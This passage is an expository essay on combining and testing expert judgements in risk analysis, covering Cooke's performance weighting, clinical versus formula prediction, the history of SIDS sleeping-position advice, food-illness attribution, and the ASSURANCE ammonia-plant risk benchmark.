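Cooke and Goossens compared ways of combining expert judgements in 45 panels. The performance-weighted combination beat both the equally weighted one and the best single expert in 27 panels. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert, so the two were identical. Equal weighting did best in one panel. However, these results were in-sample, meaning that the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. This favours performance weighting, because it gives more weight to the experts who did best on those questions.

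*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 later studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. About three-quarters of the experts would have failed a standard test of their accuracy at the 5% level, so Expert B is not unusual. An earlier draft of the analysis, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), found that most panels still had one or two members who passed. It also found that performance-weighted and equally weighted combinations failed the accuracy test about equally often on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights. Performance weights did better overall mainly because they gave narrower ranges.

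The researchers tested the methods out of sample by setting the weights on about 80% of a study's seed questions and scoring the combinations on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose which two to hold back, and they averaged over all of them. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result this strong would happen by chance about twice in ten million tries. The score for performance weights was typically 1.63 times the score for equal weights. This advantage came entirely from information, meaning considerably narrower ranges, because performance weights were slightly less accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated assessor would average.

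The test supports the method more than it supports any particular set of weights. A study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 of the questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of the eight the weight ranged from zero to 100%.

Such swings suggest that the differences between experts might be luck. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis. One expert may have been tired, another may have got convenient questions, and the scores would have come out differently on another day. To test the hypothesis, they shuffled the answers within each panel. For a panel of 15 experts, they randomly assigned the 15 answers to the first question to 15 imaginary experts, did the same for each remaining question, and scored the results. They repeated this 1,000 times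 for each study. If only luck separated the real experts, the real panels' scores should have resembled those of the shuffled panels.

In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Scrambling spreads bad answers across the panel, and a few are enough to ruin an expert's accuracy score, so a real panel scores better on average when its bad answers come from particular experts. The researchers estimate that the hypothesis that experts differ only by chance might still hold in about a fifth of the studies.

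Rejecting the random expert hypothesis does not refute the claim that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Experts may differ in skill while ten questions measure the difference too crudely for weights to help, and several mediocre opinions combined can be better than one good one. The out-of-sample test is better evidence because it compares the combinations directly.

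### What the percentages mean

The same paper reports that performance weights improved single-number predictions by 65% and equal weights by 46%, both relative to a simple average of the experts' medians. These percentages mean that the simple average's typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted one, so the combinations' errors were about 39% and 32% smaller. Compared with equal weights, performance weights reduced the typical error by only about 12%.

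Most of the improvement thus came from combining the experts' whole distributions instead of their medians, and combining distributions does not require seed questions. One question asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533 because a few very high guesses pulled it up. The medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

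Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is worse still. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averages give a range from 5 to 6. Neither expert believes the value lies there, yet the new range looks as certain as the original two. Averaging the experts' distributions preserves the disagreement, because it puts half the probability near each expert's answer.

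### The case for equal weights

Many analysts doubt that performance weights are worth the effort. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of studies in health economics, found that in most of them the analysts saw too little justification for unequal weights or no clear way to set them. The argument for equal weights rests on bracketing, which occurs when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth.

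Suppose the depot's gasket really leaks 10 times a year, and two experts estimate 6 and 16. Their errors are 4 and 6, an average of 5, but the average of their estimates is 11, which is off by only 1. If they had estimated 14 and 16, their errors would again have been 4 and 6, but the average of their estimates, 15, would have been off by 5. When the estimates fall on either side of the true rate, averaging them gives a smaller error than choosing an expert at random would give on average. Otherwise, the two errors are equal. Averaging also doesn't require anyone to work out which experts are good.

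How much an average gains depends on how far the experts' errors move together. If m experts share a bias b, and their remaining errors have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ² (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

An expert whose estimates have a bias of 3 and a variance of 16 has an expected squared error of 25. Averaging 16 such experts with the same bias reduces this error to 10 if their remaining errors are independent, but only to about 16 if those errors have a correlation of 0.39. Averaging more experts cannot reduce it below 9, the square of the shared bias.

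The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), a conference paper on whether crowds of experts are wise. It is the average correlation between experts in where the true values fell within their distributions, so it is only a rough guide to the correlation in the formula. The paper covers 10,189 forecasts from 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten seed questions. The experts' medians fell on the same side of the truth much more often than independent guesses would have. Compared with picking an expert at random, averaging the medians reduced the mean error, as a proportion of the true value, by only 0.009 per panel. Errors were no smaller in larger panels, and if anything were slightly larger.

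Cooke concludes that people who want better forecasts should look for better experts, not bigger crowds. His measure of error exaggerates the difference between the methods. In the 49 studies, the average of medians missed by a mean of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. An estimate of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount, so a few extreme overestimates of tiny quantities dominate the mean. Cooke shows that the errors have such fat tails that their running average never settles. The ratios of 1.65 and 1.46, which outliers hardly affect, are a better guide for an ordinary question.

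Scoring can sometimes correct a shared bias that averaging would leave in place. In a study for European and American nuclear regulators, eight experts judged how fast radioactive particles settle on dry surfaces. Thirteen of the 14 true values lay above the median of the equally weighted combination, which earned an accuracy score of 0.001. One expert scored 0.52 and received all the weight when the judgements were weighted by score. That expert may have been partly lucky, but without the seed questions nobody would have known that the panel as a whole was estimating too low. When a bias affects every expert, scoring can expose it but not correct it. In a related panel on how radioactive material moves through soil and plants, all four experts and every combination of them scored about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens found no satisfactory explanation and attributed the result to a small panel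 and bad luck.

### The dispute over the evidence

Critics of performance weights have run out-of-sample tests, which Cooke reviewed in 2013. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used similar tests and first found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40.

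Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, using a coin as an example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and their weights depend on how well each has predicted the tosses so far. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and their combined prediction is 0.5, which is correct. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the predicted chance of heads rises to 0.68. The analyst then tests this prediction on the removed tail, which now has a predicted chance of only 0.32. Likewise, each head has a predicted chance of only 0.32 when it is removed. Over ten tosses, this method makes the performance-weighted combination look about 87 times worse than the equally weighted one, although the two would make identical predictions about new tosses.

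The objection is sound, since leaving out a question always favours experts who got it wrong. Cooke prefers a study by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, who split the seed questions in every possible way and found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), Cooke adds that many of Lin and Cheng's scores do not match the published ones, and that six of their 28 studies cannot be identified with confidence. Much of this defence comes from the method's inventor and close colleagues, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculations.

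Even so, ten seed questions separate experts only roughly. Cooke calculated that an overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth just 60% of the time, would get a higher accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated expert 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* found that experts' weights also changed clearly with the format they used to record their uncertainty. With one format, two experts who gave opposing answers to the main question shared more than 90% of the weight, while the other format produced more even weights.

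The choice between equal and performance weights may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which estimated how much disease from various hazards comes through food, scored experts in 112 overlapping datasets. Both weightings were acceptably accurate in nearly all of them. Equal weights tended to be more accurate and performance weights much more informative, the same trade-off as in the 49 studies. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights if the combination proves well calibrated. Checking calibration still requires seed questions, so their case for testing a panel is stronger than their case for weighting it unequally.

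### Skill with probabilities and knowledge of the subject

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, two of the researchers who tested the underwriters, raise the deeper objection that seed questions reward skill with probabilities more than knowledge of the subject. If 52 of the 100 tanks had pitted floors, Expert B's median of 40 was closer than Expert A's median of 30. B may know more about tanks than A on every question, but the model gives nearly all the weight to A because B's ranges are too narrow and A's are not.

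Experts can have high accuracy scores without having much useful knowledge, as one of Cooke and Goossens's own cases shows. At each day's close, option traders in Amsterdam estimated where the share index would open the next trading day. Their accuracy score was excellent, at 0.95, but they predicted the opening no better than a formula based on past averages. The traders judged their own uncertainty well, which is valuable, but they had no information beyond what the closing price already reflected.

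In a reply also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke points out that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the large public record of how experts had scored. Bolger and Rowe responded that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are useful. Cooke and Goossens had already answered part of the objection by citing evidence that scores on general-knowledge questions do not predict scores on questions in an expert's own field. Seed questions from the field must therefore measure more than general skill with probabilities. They also accept that the people with the most detailed knowledge are sometimes not the best at expressing their uncertainty, and see that as a reason to test them.

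Each side seems right about a different use of an expert. B's overconfidence does real damage when the manager needs a probability for a calculation, however much B knows. But if the manager needs to know what could go wrong, a poor score on quantiles is little guide to B's value. An analyst who gives B no weight should still keep the causes that B added to the list, and might ask B to explain the reasoning to the others before anyone gives final numbers.

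### Letting experts influence each other

In the Classical Model, experts answer alone. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts influence each other without meeting. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and often the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior engineer to dominate. The method also works with rankings as well as numbers, so researchers have used it to rank the security risks of AI.

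Goossens and Cooke object that the original Delphi method collects single estimates, which don't show how uncertain the experts are. Delphi also tends to make experts' answers converge, and the final answers don't show whether experts moved because they heard a better argument or because they saw where the majority stood. In Cooke's 40 panels, agreement alone did not predict performance. Members whose ranges caught and missed much the same true values as the others' tended to be more accurate in accurate panels and less accurate in inaccurate ones.

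The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines group discussion with private estimates. The experts first study the question and privately give a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. They then see one another's answers anonymously and discuss the differences, with a facilitator who tries to clear up misreadings and share evidence rather than bring them to agreement. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, with equal or performance weights. At the depot, the discussion might reveal that the fitter had counted drips as leaks while the engineer had counted only spills that reached the ground, a difference that no weighting scheme would have corrected.

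An assessment should preserve some disagreements instead of combining them into one estimate. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* warns that the share of experts who hold a view may not match the probability that it is correct, and suggests reporting different views separately when the experts' values differ widely. If three engineers think a tank floor is sound and one thinks it is about to fail, a combined estimate of moderate corrosion matches none of their views.

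### What carries over to rankings

The depot's experts gave ranks, not quantiles, so the Classical Model can't score them. An analyst can still check whether each expert is consistent, though consistent answers may be inaccurate. In the method of paired comparisons, which Goossens and Cooke describe, the expert says which cause in every possible pair matters more. Someone who puts overfilling above corrosion, corrosion above the gasket and the gasket above overfilling has given circular answers. With 20 causes there are 190 pairs, and an expert without a settled view is almost certain to give some circular answers. The depot's four causes make only six pairs, so a person answering at random would avoid circular answers three times in eight.

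A better option is to turn the ranking into a question with a numerical answer. A study for the Dutch environment ministry needed failure rates for eight kinds of activity at chemical plants, but had no data on any of them. Goossens and Cooke report that the analysts set the median rate for storage tanks at one and asked experts how many times higher or lower the other rates were, with a 90% range. The seed questions asked for similar ratios between pieces of equipment whose failure rates were in published handbooks. The analysts could then apply the Classical Model to the experts' answers. The best performance weights and equal weights had the same accuracy score, 0.35, but performance weights were more informative. The depot's team could similarly estimate how many gasket leaks occur for each delivery that overfills the tank.

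If the experts will give only ranks, the analyst could ask them to rank the causes of leaks at other depots that did keep logs, and compare each ranking with the true order. The analyst would need several depots, because four causes have only 24 possible orders and a guesser would sometimes pick the right one. Ranks also don't show how sure an expert is, so the analyst could not tell a confident mistake from a hesitant one.

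Without any known answers, giving more weight to experts who agree with the rest can discount an expert who is right. Among the three who ranked the depot's causes, it would favour expert 1, whose ranking is close to both of the others, and count against expert 3, the only one to put corrosion first. If the tank floor is about to fail, the manager most needs to hear from expert 3.

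## The case for testing judgement against data

The manager could find out whether expert 3 is right by draining the tank and measuring the steel. Until someone does, the claim that corrosion matters most is a hypothesis, and so are the other experts' rankings and any average of them. Analysts who take this view want statistical validation, which means comparing a judgement with outcomes that nobody used in forming it. Seed questions provide only part of this validation, because an expert who answers them well may still have ranked the depot's four causes in the wrong order. Rae and Alexander want safety researchers to stop processing expert opinions with elaborate techniques and then presenting a particular order of risks for cargo ships as a finding.

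### Clinicians and formulas

The best-known evidence for this view comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, a person judges the information, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule turns the same information into an answer, for example by adding up weighted test scores. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing the two, and in nearly all of them the rule did at least as well as the people.

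Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) updated the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*. One of their examples is a study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 psychologists and trainees used the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients to judge whether each was psychotic or neurotic. On average, their judgements matched the patients' diagnoses 62% of the time, and the best judge's matched 67% of the time. A formula that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. Some of the judges then practised on thousands of profiles with immediate feedback, but none became as accurate as the formula.

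*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a much larger comparison. This meta-analysis put the results of 136 studies of health and behaviour on a common scale and averaged them. In each study, people and formulas had predicted the same outcomes. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experienced judges did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

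Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe formulas as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" clinicians. This is accurate, though the two tied in about half of the studies. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight studies that favoured clinicians, and attributed those results to chance and to clinicians having extra information. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies, limited to mental health practitioners, again favoured formulas, by 13% in its most stringent set of comparisons. Accuracy varied with the type of prediction and the amount of information available.

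### Why formulas do better

A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, and people don't. Suppose an expert weighs every clue exactly as the best formula would, but is gloomier on some days than on others. Let R be the reliability of the expert's judgements, here the correlation between the answers when the same cases come round twice. If the scatter has nothing to do with the outcomes, then

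expert's correlation with outcomes = √R × formula's correlation with outcomes.

With R = 0.64, a formula that correlates at 0.50 with the outcomes would predict them better than the expert, whose correlation is 0.40, although both are based on the same knowledge.

Experts also have to guess how much each warning sign matters, while an analyst with a record of outcomes can calculate it. Suppose the depot's fitter thinks a film of diesel around a gasket is a worse sign than age. If 10 of 50 newish gaskets with a film leaked within a year, and 20 of 50 old but dry ones did, a formula fitted to those results will give age more weight. The fitter may never notice this pattern because fitters aren't called out to inspect dry gaskets.

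Much of the advantage formulas have over experts probably comes from consistency. Robyn Dawes found that even crude formulas, which gave every clue the same weight, often predicted better than experts, provided that someone had chosen sensible clues and knew whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Choosing the clues takes expertise. People seem to be good at gathering information but less good at combining it, so an analyst can reasonably ask the fitter to rate how worn each gasket looks and then enter the rating into a formula.

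### Broken legs

Meehl pointed out that a formula cannot account for a fact that nobody built into it. A formula might predict, from a professor's habits, that the professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred among the cases the analyst used to build it. A forklift collision with the depot's outlet valve yesterday would be the same kind of exception.

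Experts too often decide that a case is an exception to a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl looked at studies in which clinicians saw a formula's prediction and could overrule it. The clinicians generally did worse than if they had always accepted the prediction, because they changed more right answers than wrong ones.

Overriding an accurate formula makes predictions worse unless the expert is good at spotting its errors. Suppose a formula predicts whether gaskets will last the winter and is right in 80 cases out of 100, and the fitter reverses 20 of its predictions. If the fitter has no special insight into those 20, about 16 of them were right and 4 were wrong, so accuracy drops to 68%. The fitter avoids lowering accuracy only if at least half of the reversed predictions were wrong, although only a fifth of all the formula's predictions are. Evidence as clear as a leg in plaster easily meets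 that standard, but a bad feeling about a valve probably doesn't. Some experts meet it regularly, such as the weather forecasters who improved on statistical forecasts, but they get prompt feedback on every change they make. The depot could give the fitter similar feedback by recording each reversal, with the reason, and counting how many turned out to be right.

### Advice on how babies should sleep

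Experts can share a mistake for decades if nobody compares their advice with what happens to the people who follow it. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, traced the advice on sleeping position in 83 books and pamphlets available in the UK between 1940 and 2002. They also pooled the results of 40 studies that compared the sleeping positions of healthy babies with those of babies who died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the term for sudden deaths that investigators cannot explain.

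In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, reported that two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated lay face down, although babies did not usually sleep that way at the time. A brief health campaign then advised parents against the position. In 1945 the paediatrician Woolley rejected Abramson's idea after covering babies' faces with layers of blankets. The oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet, and the babies moved if they could not breathe freely. Woolley also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. The experiment was evidence about suffocation, but it could not show whether babies who slept on their fronts died more often. Front sleeping may kill in another way, by weakening a baby's control of breathing and circulation and making it harder for the baby to wake.

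Until the mid-1950s nearly all childcare books recommended that babies sleep on their back or side, but many then switched to the front. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. By 1958 Spock was arguing that a baby lying face up is more likely to choke on vomit, and may get a flattened head from always turning to the same side. Many authors repeated these arguments, and others added that front sleeping reduced wind or coughing. Some disagreed, including one who in 1966 called front sleeping an "American fashion" that carried a risk of suffocation. But some books recommended the front until 1988, and from the mid-1950s to 1990 few advised putting babies on their backs, which is the safest position.

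The argument that babies on their backs are more likely to choke on vomit was reasoning from a mechanism, which experts are supposed to do best. Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies in this position inhale vomit more often. The agreement between authors added little support because they were repeating one another's reasons, which nobody had tested.

By 1970, researchers had some relevant data. In a London study published in 1965, 25% of 107 babies who died suddenly lay on their fronts, while 11% of 183 living babies usually slept that way. In a Northern Ireland study published in 1970, the figures were 7% of 139 and 4% of 143. Gilbert and colleagues pooled the two studies and found that the odds of SIDS were about three times as high for front sleeping as for back sleeping (odds ratio 2.93). The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 7.47, so chance alone was an unlikely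 explanation.

This evidence looks stronger in hindsight than it would have in 1970. The London researchers had compared the position in which some babies died with the one in which others usually slept. When Gilbert and colleagues compared sleeping on the front with all other positions combined, the pooled result did not become statistically significant until 1986, when five studies gave an odds ratio of 3.00. A careful analyst in 1970 might have hesitated to reverse the advice, but would have had an excellent reason to do another study.

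No study of whether sleeping on the front raises a baby's risk of SIDS appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several researchers were collecting data. Froggatt, who ran the Northern Irish study, doubted its result because the result held for the babies' usual position but not for their position at death. Bergman reported that 85% of SIDS babies in a large American study lay on their fronts and said this was normal in the community, but gave no figures for living babies. When recorded SIDS deaths rose in the UK, people attributed the rise to changes in how doctors classified deaths. Nobody published an overview of the studies until 1988. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) lists studies up to 1991 from nine countries and territories, all pointing to a higher risk for babies who sleep on their fronts.

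The UK began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. SIDS fell by 50% to 70% in many countries as parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts, and Gilbert and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence that the position was harmful. In *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), the American Academy of Pediatrics, which changed its advice in 1992, also reports a major decrease, though it thinks some of the more recent decline may come from doctors assigning deaths to other causes.

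To estimate how many deaths the old advice caused, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that without it the SIDS rate in England and Wales would have stayed at 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births, the rate in the year after the campaign. On that assumption, the advice caused 11,000 deaths there between 1974 and 1991, or nearly 12 a week, and at least 50,000 more in the rest of Europe, the United States and Australasia. They call the calculation for England and Wales crude. It assumes the advice caused the whole difference in rates, and a review in 1970 would have prevented that many deaths only if doctors had believed it and parents had quickly heard about it. But even a tenth as many deaths would far outweigh the cost of doing the review.

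The outcome data also had a flaw, which made front sleeping look safer than it was. The pooled odds ratio for front against back sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later studies. Gilbert and colleagues suspect a "healthy adopter" effect, in which families who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk anyway. While books recommended front sleeping, these families' babies lowered the death rate among front sleepers. Once the advice changed, they lowered the rate among back sleepers instead. If babies in the other families had about 1.5 times the risk throughout, a true odds ratio of 4.5 would appear as roughly 3 before the change and 6.8 after it. With the same distortion, a true ratio of 1.5 would have looked like no effect before the change. Bereaved parents may also have misreported how their babies slept once everyone knew which position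 was dangerous, so the healthy adopter effect is not certain.

### Which foods make people ill

Experts and data can also disagree when, unlike with sleeping position, neither is plainly right. They do so over which foods make Americans ill. In *Using Expert Elicitation To Link Foodborne Illnesses in the United States* (2007), Hoffmann, Fischbeck and colleagues asked 42 food safety experts about 11 pathogens. For each pathogen, the experts estimated what share of the illnesses came from each of 11 kinds of food, with a 90% range. The researchers did not score the experts because, as they had explained in *Eliciting Information on Uncertainty from Heterogeneous Expert Panels* (2006), the answers drew on everything from microbiology to kitchen habits, and no comparable task had a known answer.

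In *Ranking the Disease Burden of 14 Pathogens in Food Sources*, Batz, Hoffmann and Morris (2012) then ranked 168 pathogen-food combinations by the harm they do. They could divide each pathogen's harm among foods using either the experts' answers or official outbreak records, and their longer account, *Ranking the Risks* (2011), gives both. The records cover nearly 6,200 outbreaks from 1998 to 2008, but investigators had traced only about 2,800 to a single food or dish.

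| Pathogen and food | Experts' share of illnesses | Share of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Campylobacter, poultry | 72% | 19% |
| Campylobacter, dairy | 8% | 49% |
| Salmonella, poultry | 35% | 22% |
| Salmonella, eggs | 22% | 11% |
| E. coli O157, beef | 68% | 53% |
| Norovirus, seafood | 34% | 9% |
| Vibrio, seafood | 97% | 99% |

The experts and the outbreak data agree about Vibrio. They differ most about Campylobacter, a common cause of diarrhoea, for which they rank poultry and dairy in opposite order. Differences in food categories partly explain some of the other gaps. Investigators often blamed a mixed dish, such as a salad, without identifying the ingredient, while the experts had no category for mixed dishes and assigned the illnesses to ingredients. Mixed dishes account for 46% of the norovirus outbreaks and 19% of the Salmonella outbreaks, but only 11% of the Campylobacter outbreaks,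 which is too few to explain the difference over poultry and dairy.

There is good reason to distrust the outbreak records on Campylobacter, because most people who get food poisoning are not part of a recognised outbreak. There are about 1,700 Campylobacter illnesses for every one in the outbreak records, compared with 44 for Listeria. An official estimate based on outbreaks once attributed 66% of Campylobacter illnesses to dairy, and Food Engineering reported that most of those outbreaks involved raw milk or cheese made from it. A batch of raw milk can make a whole group ill, which investigators may trace, but an undercooked chicken may make one person ill who never sees a doctor. A separate study of individual cases pointed to chicken, turkey and other meat from restaurants, which fits the experts' view better. US agencies now leave Campylobacter out of their outbreak-based estimates.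 FDA's *IFSAC Releases Annual Report for 2023 on Sources of Foodborne Illness* (2026) gives figures for Salmonella, E. coli O157 and Listeria only, and Food Safety Magazine reports that the agencies are still evaluating other methods for Campylobacter.

That doesn't make the experts right in general. They knew about the outbreaks when they answered, so their estimates are not an independent check. Batz and colleagues therefore refused to average the two sources, which would have counted the outbreaks twice. The experts also answered in 2003, and some of their answers conflict with later evidence. They attributed 41% of the illness from Toxoplasma, a parasite with no recorded outbreaks in the period, to pork. A 2009 study of individual cases linked the illness instead to raw minced beef, rare lamb and locally cured, dried or smoked meat.

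The experts' answers showed how uncertain they were. In the Resources article *Attributing U.S. Foodborne Illness to Food Consumption*, Hoffmann reports that they disagreed about Toxoplasma and gave wide ranges. They agreed on how much Campylobacter comes from fruit and vegetables and gave narrow ranges, even though their answers did not match the outbreak data. It seems reasonable to trust them more about Campylobacter than about Toxoplasma, but confident experts can be wrong, as they were in babycare books.

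Batz and colleagues used outbreak data unless they found strong evidence against it, so they relied on the experts for Campylobacter, Toxoplasma and two other pathogens. This choice determines which combination of pathogen and food ranks first. They estimate that Americans lose 13,256 quality-adjusted life years (a measure that combines early death with time spent in poor health) to Campylobacter annually. With the experts' percentages, poultry accounts for 9,541 of these, and Campylobacter in poultry ranks first of all 168 combinations. With the outbreak percentages, poultry would account for about 2,570 and fall to eighth place on this measure, and Campylobacter in dairy would come first with about 6,470. The researchers tested how the ranking changed if they counted ill people instead of outbreaks, but they kept the experts' figures for Campylobacter, so the test could not show this change.

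### What a formula needs

A test of expert judgement needs recorded outcomes from similar cases, as do the formulas that Kahneman and Klein discuss. The studies of sleeping position had them, because the authorities record infant deaths and a baby born in 1990 is much like one born in 1970. Records of food poisoning are patchy even in the United States and barely exist in many countries. The World Health Organization's latest estimates of the sources of foodborne disease, which cover 194 countries, still rely on structured expert judgement, according to Food Safety Magazine.

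The depot's four causes also differ in how well data can test the experts' judgement. If the gasket leaks ten times a year, a log will soon show whether the experts are right about it. An inspector can check their judgement of corrosion by measuring the tank floor, without waiting for a leak. Past overfills would be a poor guide even if someone could reconstruct them, because they happened before the manager bought the better level alarm. A truck strike may never appear in the log, and experts who are right about gaskets may still be wrong about trucks. The manager must therefore rely on the experts' reasoning alone to decide whether to put a barrier in front of the pipework.

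## How far experts disagree, and why

Careful experts can disagree about the same truck, pipe or tank, and what a manager should do about it depends on why they disagree. A short conversation will help if the fitter and the engineer mean different things by "truck strike", but probably not if they disagree about how tired drivers behave. ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001, measured how far professional risk analysts disagreed about one chemical plant and then looked for the causes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

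### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The plant stores ammonia for a fertiliser factory. Ammonia is toxic and turns to gas unless kept cold or under pressure. One refrigerated tank holds 15,000 tonnes at −33°C, and ten pressurised tanks hold 100 tonnes each. Ships, trucks and a pipeline bring the ammonia in. Seven teams from six countries, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO, analysed the plant, each in its own way. They had the same documents, questioned the staff and visited the site once, for two days.

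Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, recall that 11 teams took part in an earlier exercise, the Benchmark Exercise on Major Hazards Analysis, between 1988 and 1990. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, that exercise also concerned an ammonia store. Another CORDIS entry describes a plan for a Dutch ministry to run the same software as one of the teams, so that the organisers could separate differences between teams from differences between methods. The final results of the earlier exercise varied enormously, but the organisers could not trace the reasons in enough detail. In ASSURANCE, the teams therefore worked in phases, and the organisers compared their results after each one.

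In the first, qualitative phase, one team used HAZOP, another worked backwards from accidents to their causes, and others used checklists or structured "what if" questions. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the teams' lists of accidents differed in detail but that every team had found the most important ones. This conclusion seems a little generous. *ASSURANCE* (Hourtolou, 2002), the French team's account, shows which accidents each team kept for further study at the refrigerated tank and the ship terminal. All seven kept a rupture of the tank's 20-inch outlet pipe, but only five kept a rupture of the arm that unloads liquid ammonia from ships. Four of the six teams that later estimated frequencies rated the arm rupture the most likely accident.

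The teams also used the same words for very different frequencies. One team called an event "probable" if it would happen between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million years, a range another team called "very improbable". One team's lowest category covered everything rarer than once in 100 years. Every frequency that any team later calculated falls into that category, so this scale would have given all the accidents the same frequency rating. Words for severity also varied, and one team called lasting injuries outside the site "catastrophic" while another rated them only as serious. Few teams had fixed definitions, and most changed them from project to project.

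Hourtolou thinks the vocabulary had little effect on the rest of the analysis, because the teams kept the most severe accidents however unlikely they seemed. The vocabulary could do more harm when analysts report to officials or the public, who may see only the words.

The French team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before an accident could happen, rather than estimating frequencies. By this count, a truck tank rupture was among the most likely accidents and a failure of the ship-unloading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of what the other teams found. Counting safeguards does not account for how reliable they are. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in five will all fail 8 times in 1,000, while a single good one might fail once in 1,000. Hourtolou describes the method as experimental.

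### How far the frequencies differed

In the quantitative phase, the other six teams estimated how often each of eleven agreed accidents would happen. The last column below shows the spread after the teams repeated the calculation with some shared assumptions.

| Accident | Lowest estimate (per year) | Highest estimate (per year) | Highest ÷ lowest | After shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
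| Truck-unloading arm fails | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch ship-loading pipe ruptures | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch outlet pipe of a pressurised tank ruptures | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship-unloading arm fails | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 615 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 3,100 |
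| 20-inch outlet pipe of the refrigerated tank ruptures | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 15 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 50 |
| 8-inch supply pipe leaks badly | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 33 |
| 4-inch pipe between the two stores breaks | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 19 |

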